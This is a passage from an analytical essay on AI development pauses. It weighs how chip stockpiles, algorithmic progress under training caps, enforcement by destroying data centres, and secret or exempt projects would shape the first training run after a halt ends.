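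Forethought estimates that destroying the factories and robots as well would mean destroying most of the physical economy. It suggests that as the overhang grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, and do so without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then lead to the same destruction as a real violation.

The AI Futures Project has answered part of this. Kokotajlo agreed in the Lawfare interview that destroying the data centres would crash the economy. He expected governments to do it only in a grave crisis, when each already feared that the other would reach superintelligence and attack. They might then fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and using a prepared method to destroy them would be less likely to start a world war. That is a good argument for having the switches once the deal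 has openly broken down. It doesn't help much with an ambiguous violation, when a government that isn't sure it has been cheated must decide within days whether to wreck its own economy.

The mechanism matters less for a halt by the United States alone, because the AI Futures Project expects China to catch up in about a year. At Plan A's rate of growth, chips would multiply about fivefold in that time. Takeoff would then last four to seven months instead of a year (see the first column of results in the table).

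### Holding back chips instead of methods

Forethought would rather see a deal stop the production of AI chips and the building of chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better methods. Much less compute would then be available if the deal failed. But better methods are easier to steal than chips, and some may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought suggests tightening security and favoring methods that work only at large scale or on special hardware, so that small covert projects gain little from them.

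The paper expresses uncertainty about which approach is safer. Its main argument for beginning with methods is that this choice is easier to reverse. If new methods prove dangerous, a world short of chips can build more, though this takes time, but it would be very hard to give up thousands of times as many chips once they were built, even after learning that compute destruction didn't work.

This seems right for chips, but training methods are even harder to take back, because a published method stays known even if a government destroys the data centres. The argument therefore depends on how well companies could keep new methods secret over many years.

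### Halting research as well as training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose holding back both. They think nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

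The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Governments would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. If the ban worked, far fewer unused methods would build up than under Plan A.

Some build-up would remain. Scher and colleagues expect better methods and data to make models at the 10^24 limit more capable, perhaps much more capable, by the time an agreement takes effect. The signatories could lower the limit in response. Chips could also accumulate, because the main provisions have governments locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, but don't stop production. Factories could keep selling chips for running existing models, and after a collapse the buyers could use them for training.

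However, a collapse of the agreement would start from a lower level of capability than a collapse of Plan A, because the agreement aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, while Plan A holds it at the edge of that point. Developers would first have to build a system that can automate AI research, so the rest of the world might have more warning, though perhaps not much more given 100 times the chips.

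Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. Members could sabotage a superintelligence project if sanctions and other pressure failed to stop it, but a collapse of the agreement would break up the coalition meant to do this.

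*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the risk of a breakdown counts against a full shutdown. If an international slowdown has an even chance of failing within ten years, researchers would learn more in that time under a deal that let them study more capable AI than under a full shutdown. This assumes that developers can safely build and control the more capable systems in the meantime, which Scher and colleagues reject.

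A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed a shutdown in which governments would also destroy many existing chips, the chip factories and the specialised machines that equip them, and disperse the teams who know how to build them. The commenter estimated that if the deal then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Governments could use that time to revive the deal.

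One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a covert project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would be tiny compared with the legal data centres. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, it might be the largest AI project left, and ten years of secret work on methods could bring it close to automating AI research. The commenter thought spies would probably find the project, and most of its chips would wear out after about five years with no way to replace them.

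## Measurements of chips and data centres built up during a halt

In Forethought's calculation, the world's stock of AI chips grows about fivefold a year, and in Gan's model a lab's compute quadruples every year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates the actual growth from company accounts, analysts' reports and disclosures about data centres. It counts chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, and a newer chip that does 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

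Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Installation takes a quarter or two, so only 12 to 16 million of these were running. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6-fold a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate the stock would grow about 18-fold in three years, far less than the hundredfold growth projected for the first three years of Plan A. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China.

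The leading developers have grown faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which matches Gan's assumption. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
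| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their compute faster than everyone else for long. Together they used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they kept quadrupling their compute while the world's stock tripled, they would be using about 80 percent of it within five years. Soon after that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

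The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 percent of their top speed, about 195,000 H100s could complete that run in 100 days. That is little more than 1 percent of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. The size of the first run after a halt therefore depends more on how a company divides its own chips than on how many chips exist worldwide.

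### How companies divide their chips

The final run that produces a released model uses only a small part of the compute used to develop it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. In 2025, OpenAI used about as much compute to serve customers as it did for research, so final runs probably took around a twentieth of its total.

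A developer with no unused chips could therefore still enlarge its first run after a halt by taking chips away from customers and experiments. This would be quicker than using stockpiled chips, which would still need a building, cooling and power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips usually takes one to two years to build. Chips that served customers during the halt are already installed and powered. Under the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, where companies may use their compute only to serve customers, this would be true of most chips when the halt ended.

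The figure of a twentieth is an average over the year, so it overstates the room for a larger run. If OpenAI did all its final training in three months, that training used about 40 percent of its research chips during those months. Stopping every experiment would have made the run only 2.5 times as large, and any further increase would have taken chips away from serving customers.

### Moving chips from customers to training

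Customers are probably the main obstacle. In 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and that this "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company needed the chips to serve users and run experiments. After a halt, customers would probably be using an even larger share, partly under contracts that the company couldn't end immediately. They also pay for the chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

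A company could keep its customers and rent more chips instead. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Earlier in the year it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built to train its own models, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Evidently a developer can rent large blocks of chips quickly. After a halt, though, every developer would be looking for chips at the same time. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 even without a restart.

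Some chips are more useful than others for a large training run. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so training works best at one site with very fast connections, whereas companies can serve customers from many separate sites. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but this is somewhat less efficient.

The largest single site is therefore a soft limit on the size of a run. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, enough to complete a run more than five times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. If the trend continued through a two-year halt, the largest site's capacity would grow almost 11-fold, though companies' plans for sites opening by the start of 2028 imply growth closer to fivefold. Since the total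 stock would grow about sevenfold, networking might somewhat limit the first run after the halt but would not prevent a large one.

Power would be a problem mainly for chips that had sat idle, or that a company wanted to gather in one place. Spare parts matter more for training than for serving, because one failed chip can hold up an entire training run. Chips bought during a halt might also be less suited to training, since companies would choose them for serving customers, which depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but raw computing power only 2.6-fold. Growth in serving capacity would therefore overstate growth in training capacity.

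### The first run after a two-year halt

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when a two-year halt begins, half for research and half for customers. Its last run before the halt used 20 of the 50 research units, or 40 percent, for three months. During the halt its stock grows 2.6-fold a year, to 676 units. The first permitted run also uses 40 percent of the research chips for three months. Each row of the table adds a deduction to the row above.

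| Assumption | Units for research | Size of first run, compared with the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 2.6-fold a year | 338 | 6.8 times |
| Chips wear out after three years | 319 | 6.4 times |
| All other chips from before the halt are too old to use | 288 | 5.8 times |
| Customers keep 80 percent of the chips instead of half | 115 | 2.3 times |

Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts between three and six years. If chips last only three, every chip that was more than a year old when the halt began has worn out by the time it ends, which removes 38 units. The next row also excludes the other 62 units from before the halt as obsolete. This is a harsh assumption, because old chips could serve customers and free newer ones for training. Even so, wear and obsolescence together remove only 15 percent of the stock, since most of it is less than two years old. The share that customers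 keep makes a much larger difference.

By AI Impacts' measure, these figures are an overhang of 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude, before counting better methods. A company in a hurry could multiply each figure by 2.5 by stopping all experiments and giving the run every research chip for three months. The figures would then range from 5.8 in the last row to 17 in the first.

Without a halt, training runs growing fivefold a year would have become 25 times as large over the same two years. To match that immediately, the company in the example would need 500 of its 676 units, about three quarters of its chips. A company that had quadrupled its compute each year would have 1,600 units and would need less than a third of them. A company that keeps outgrowing the industry could therefore catch up fully in the size of its training runs, but average growth in the chip stock doesn't guarantee this.

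### Whether a halt would shrink the stockpile

The example assumes that companies keep buying chips as fast as before. Some opponents of the overhang argument think they would not. If AI companies couldn't train larger models, they would want fewer chips. Investors would then put less money into chip design, factories and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. A halt would hold back all of these inputs to AI progress, so developers would still face most of the old bottlenecks when it ended. On this view, a halt reduces the time researchers have with increasingly capable models only if developers use up the overhang very quickly, within months or perhaps a year.

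The usual reply is that most of the demand would remain if the halt covered only the largest runs. People would still pay to use existing models, and companies would still train smaller ones. Factory capacity also limits chip production, so fewer orders might shorten the queue without reducing output. Investors and students would change their plans only if they expected the halt to last for years.

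Spending in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the reply, at least for a short halt. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that this still wasn't enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the amount of text customers want AI models to process is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process it grows 3.4-fold. If a halt let a company move all its research chips to serving customers, its serving capacity would roughly double, and at those growth rates new demand would absorb the extra in about eight months. Chip supply was also tight in 2025, when advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks on AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

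Long contracts would also keep AI companies paying for computing during a halt. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

Demand has grown so fast partly because the models have improved, which weakens the reply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while demand for coding and agent work surged. Without new frontier models, growth would probably slow. Investment also depends increasingly on outside money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Lenders who had counted on more capable models might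 become cautious.

Some computing power would still build up even if spending fell sharply. Epoch estimates that the computing power a given sum buys has risen by about 30 percent a year. If spending on chips stayed flat from the start of the halt, the 100 units in the example would become 284 after two years instead of 676, or 192 if spending halved at once and stayed there. After the same deductions as in the table, the first run in the flat-spending case would be about 0.7 times the size of the last one before the halt. The company could still make it 1.8 times as large by stopping all experiments.

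How soon a fall in demand affected the stock would depend on construction times. Epoch AI gives these estimates of the time from planning to use:

| Way of adding compute | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | About 0 |
| Buying chips | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

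Some projects are much faster. For example, xAI built the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days. But many of the data centres due to open during a two-year halt would already be under construction when it began, and their owners would have good reason to finish them. Lower demand would limit the buildup more in a halt of five years or more, because by then companies would have cancelled the factories and power plants meant to supply its later years. Rebuilding that capacity would take years, which would slow the restart. The argument that a halt shrinks its own overhang is therefore strongest for long halts, unless governments plan to keep building chips throughout, as they do in Plan A.

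Epoch also expects investors to expand in steps, checking the returns from each increase in compute before paying for the next. A halt would deprive them of evidence about what larger models could earn, which would make them more cautious. If the first large model after the halt sold well, investment could recover quickly.

### Racing to avoid an overhang

Some people go further and conclude from the overhang argument that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that little spare compute builds up and progress stays gradual. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call racing suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make AI systems care about what their designers want.

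They also doubt that racing would keep progress gradual. An AI that needed much of the world's compute might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster systems could soon follow. They see plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. And if training takes the most compute, finishing a run frees the chips to run many copies of the new model, so every large run ends with an overhang, with or without a halt.

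Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman, who made this kind of argument in 2023, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. OpenAI's compute did grow about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. That growth is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI was trying to limit the overhang, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

Their point about freed chips is stronger, and the measurements support it. Grok 4's training run needed only about 1 percent of the world's running chips, so racing has not kept the stock of spare compute small. This weakens the case for racing much more than it weakens the worry about a halt, because a larger stock of chips would still speed up AI progress if AI crossed a threshold after which it improves very quickly.

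## Measurements of algorithmic progress without frontier training runs

Better methods would make the first training run after a halt more capable than a run of the same size before it. Researchers express algorithmic progress as a yearly gain. The gain is threefold if developers need a third as much training compute as they did a year earlier to reach the same capability. Multiplying a run's compute by this gain gives its *effective compute*.

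*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Over a two-year halt, those rates would compound to 9-fold and 3,600-fold gains. However, the two estimates measure different things, and neither measures progress under a cap on training.

### Where the low and high estimates come from

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted an equation to hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023, relating how well each one predicts text to its size, training data and date. They credited better methods with any improvement over time that size and data couldn't explain. The study covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. With updated data, the 95 percent range runs from 1.5 to 64. The equation also assumes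 that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the lead author, admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is false, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pre-training. For each of several capability scores, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average is 57-fold a year and the median is 16-fold. Results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, because only a handful of models set each trend. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. A commenter thought even the lower results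 somewhat too high, partly because newer models reason at length before answering, which saves training compute but uses more compute each time someone runs the model.

Scher measures *catch-up*, which is how fast developers can reproduce a capability that already exists. They can do this quickly because they know it is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (*distillation*). But distillation doesn't take anyone past the strongest existing model. The size of a capability jump depends on progress at the frontier, meaning how much more a very large run would achieve with the new methods. The figure of 60 is therefore a poor guide to the size of a jump. It is more useful for estimating how small a run could eventually match today's best models, which matters for secret and exempt work.

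Epoch AI guesses that efficiency at the frontier rises 10-fold a year, including gains from later training stages, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho finds even this rate hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year the newer design would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different.

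Better training data explains part of the gap. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every pairing of yearly model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold total expected if the two gains multiplied. That yearly gain is about half the one Ho and colleagues found, probably in part because some methods only help in larger runs.

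### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the compute. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute and estimate that the transformer would need 352 times less.

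They estimate that the methods they studied together produced a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain comes from two changes whose value grows with compute: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP, the gain over about ten years could be only 20-fold, or roughly 1.35-fold a year.

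The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, to runs about 100,000 times as large as the largest LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. Ho and colleagues also let the benefit of scale change over time in their equation, but this made almost no difference. The experiments are still better evidence on this point. Compute and publication date rose together in the historical record, so it is hard to tell from a fitted equation whether a gain came from newer methods or larger runs.

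If much of the gain depends on scale, a halt slows measured progress but may store up a larger jump. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Better methods help only as far as there is compute to exploit them. Suppose A and T are both 1 when a halt begins. Researchers could raise A to 10 during the halt and see no improvement at all, because T is still 1. If the first run afterwards is 6.8 times as large, C rises to 46, whereas with the old methods it would have risen only to 6.8.

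However, researchers in that position would have little reason to look for methods they couldn't use, and no way to check that they worked. Some of the methods they found would also fail at large scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. The first large run after a halt would therefore be partly a test of which methods still work at that scale.

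How much this matters depends on the cap. Gundlach and colleagues compare runs that differ in size by a factor of 100,000 or more. A halt that banned only runs as large as Grok 4's would let researchers test ideas at a tenth of that size, leaving few surprises at full scale. Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted test would be 1/500 the size of Grok 4's run.

### Research without large experiments

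Developing an algorithmic innovation often takes very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 could have been developed by researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

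These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and they cover only past innovations. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the compute required grew 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow progress noticeably.

A team could invent the transformer with very little compute, but most of its value appeared only in runs thousands of times larger. A training cap would therefore slow the invention of new methods less than it would slow proof that they work at scale.

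Progress under a cap also depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for missing experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and research compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can keep progress going with a fixed amount of compute, but if it is below 1, the lack of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

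Two models gave opposite results. In the model that counted research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could easily replace compute. In the model that counted how many experiments of near-frontier size a company could run, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

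The data can't show which model is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second result, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

Even under the pessimistic model, researchers could still run enough experiments during some halts. Normally the frontier run grows along with the research chips, so a company can't run many more experiments of that size. Under a cap, the largest permitted run stays the same size while chips accumulate. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth used in the previous section, a company could run almost seven times as many cap-sized experiments after two years. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter, customers-only pause, research would continue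 at a reduced rate according to one model and almost stop according to the other.

### What a training cap leaves free

Models also gain capability after pre-training. In *reasoning training*, developers reward a model for solving problems correctly, and it learns to work through them at length. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o using less than 10 percent more compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed these scores.

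If a cap counted only a model's own training, companies could also use large amounts of compute to generate artificial training data or build the *reward models* that grade a model's answers during reasoning training. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing artificial data took the equivalent of about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Tools such as web search and code execution improve a finished model without any training.

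Companies could apply some of these gains to existing models immediately. Capability would then rise during the halt, so the halt would delay progress by less. These gains wouldn't add to any jump afterward unless the same methods also improved the next model.

Reasoning training would probably improve the first large model trained after the halt. It relies on a strong pre-trained model, and Epoch AI suggests it would have been wasted on one as small as GPT-2. A company could spend the halt refining its training problems and reward models, then apply them to a much larger model as soon as pre-training finished. It could also train that model on synthetic data stored during the halt, though Patel and Han stress that they did not test how far such data can replace new human-written text. Tools would carry over too, but a stronger model might need less help from them. Distillation would add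 least, since the companies would already have had the model they were copying.

### Whether scarcity produces better methods

Some researchers expect a cap to push research towards efficiency. Barnett thinks scarcity would lead researchers to run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for methods that suit small runs. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs, and that under a lasting cap they might find methods that make better use of small ones. University labs already do this to some extent.

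Others expect a cap to slow the discovery of methods as well. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make the most valuable ideas harder to recognise, because these may look unremarkable in small tests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model fitted to a period of fast compute growth. In that model, growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute, so halving one halves the other. Nobody has tested this result under a cap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold there, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold. But it finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where work would continue under a cap.

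Both sides could be right about different kinds of research. Patel and Han point out that much past work on model design removed obstacles to training at large scale, such as runs that became unstable or used too much memory. Researchers would not encounter the next set of obstacles during a halt, so they would not solve them. Small models could become much more efficient while knowledge of how to train very large ones did not advance. The efficiency gains would make a cap harder to enforce, and the gap in knowledge would make the first run after the halt less likely to go smoothly.

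China offers a rough natural experiment because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to it. According to Scher's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4, which had reached the same band of capability scores less than three months earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, since Grok models have a reputation for using huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Some of DeepSeek's efficiency came from its own inventions. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five itself, though companies tend to cite their own work.

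Distillation from American models makes it hard to say how much more the chip shortage contributed. Epoch AI thinks distillation plausibly helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months, but does not estimate how much. Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

Export controls also differ from a halt because they made chips scarce without limiting the size of a run, and American companies kept releasing stronger models that Chinese developers could learn from. In a worldwide halt, developers could copy only the models that existed when it began. The Chinese record is therefore good evidence that developers short of chips can catch up, but it provides little evidence about whether they could advance the frontier by themselves.

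### AI systems doing the research

AI systems now do some of the work of choosing experiments, which could partly make up for a shortage of compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this on eight AI research tasks. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37).

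This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So far, AI has therefore improved faster at matching an expert's result cheaply than at surpassing it. The tasks gave quick feedback and were easy to score, which probably favours AI.

Even at the chip's full speed, 40 hours on an H100 is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below any proposed cap on training runs. A halt would therefore allow such experiments unless it also restricted research, which Barnett thinks governments would need to do in any halt of more than a few months. However, the three-month doubling comes from the release of new models. During a halt, AI models would get better at research only as far as developers could improve existing models or train better ones below the cap.

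AI capability could still accelerate under a fixed cap on training compute if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to make the next improvement larger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The figure has been about 9 percent since early 2025. It relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure is rising. If it passed 15 percent, a halt on frontier training alone could delay AI progress by much less.

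Companies would also have spare chips on which to run more copies of their existing AI researchers. In one test of agents that speed up the training of a small language model, progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a general ceiling. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited compute can raise research capacity to at most

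1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone. Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is one half, automating half of the tasks raises capacity at most 4-fold, and automating 90 percent raises it up to 100-fold. The effect of spare chips therefore depends heavily on how much of the research AI can already do when the halt begins.

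### Combining chips and methods

In the example from the previous section, the first run after a two-year halt was between 2.3 and 6.8 times as large as the last run before it. Without the halt, runs would have grown 25-fold. The table multiplies these figures by different rates of algorithmic progress. The remaining delay is how much earlier developers would have started a run with the same effective compute without the halt.

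| Yearly gain from methods without a halt | Yearly gain during the halt | First run with 2.3 times the compute | Delay left | First run with 6.8 times the compute | Delay left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | None | 2.3-fold | 20 months | 6.8-fold | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 17 months | 15-fold | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 21-fold | 11 months | 61-fold | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 21-fold | 15 months | 61-fold | 11 months |
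| 10-fold | 10-fold | 230-fold | 7 months | 680-fold | 4 months |

A gain of 1.5-fold a year is close to what Patel and Han measured in small runs. The rows with no slowdown apply only if researchers lose nothing by working below the cap, which is unlikely given the evidence on scale.

The first run's gain in effective compute varies about 300-fold across the table, but the remaining delay ranges only from 4 to 20 months. Faster algorithmic progress makes the gain larger, but it also means that developers would have advanced further without a halt. The remaining delay depends most on how much the halt slows the search for methods. If the halt doesn't slow the search at all, the remaining delay comes only from the shortage of chips.

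The table also assumes that methods help a large run as much as a small one. The delay would shrink by another two or three months if methods developed during the halt were twice as valuable at full scale, and grow by the same amount if they were half as valuable.

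## Evidence on secret and exempt work that surfaces when a halt ends

The first large run after a halt may also draw on work that most developers didn't know about during the halt. What that work adds depends on where it came from.

| Source | Finished model | Methods | Trained staff | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project | Possibly stronger than any public model | Secret, and tried out in forbidden runs | A small team with recent practice in large runs | Output from its own models |
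| Country outside the halt | Probably already in open use | Partly published | An industry that never stopped | Output from its models and records of their use |
| Sub-threshold work | Efficient small models | Many, but untested at full scale | Most of the world's researchers, out of practice with large runs | Training data stored for later |

Sub-threshold work would be the least surprising, since companies would sell their small models throughout the halt. A covert team's experience could be very valuable, because the team would have dealt with the problems of very large runs while everyone else worked below the cap. But the team would probably be small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI or to making its chips. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands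 could contribute to the research. Barnett argues that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

### Why a hidden method can matter more than a hidden model

Suppose a covert project trains a model with a twentieth of the compute of the largest run before the halt, using methods 30 times as efficient. Its effective compute is 1.5 times the old record, which is barely an advance. Now suppose the methods reach a company that obeyed the halt and kept buying chips. If its first permitted run is 6.8 times as large as its last one, as in the earlier example with average chip growth, the methods raise its effective compute to 204 times the old record.

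This assumes that the company had found no better methods of its own and that the secret methods work equally well at full scale. If its researchers had already found a tenfold gain by the same route, the secret methods would add only a factor of three.

A method is also easy to share, since one engineer may be able to explain it, though the recipient still has to complete a training run. The danger is greatest when the same government has both the covert project and a large legal stock of chips, because it doesn't have to transfer either one. The earlier example in which a quarter of research capacity continued in secret assumed similar access to chips. A project without many chips would have good reason not to share its methods.

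The main exception is a hidden model that can do AI research. Barnett points out that a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open models fit in about a terabyte of storage. A company that obtained such a model could immediately run vast numbers of copies on its existing chips.

### How a fixed limit covers less each year

Exempt work grows more capable during a long halt even if everyone obeys the rules. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes two stages. Better methods first bring dangerous models within the legal limit on training compute, so governments have to lower it. Later, developers can train such models on groups of chips too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

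The table shows how long it would take for a run at a fixed limit to match Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at the rates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

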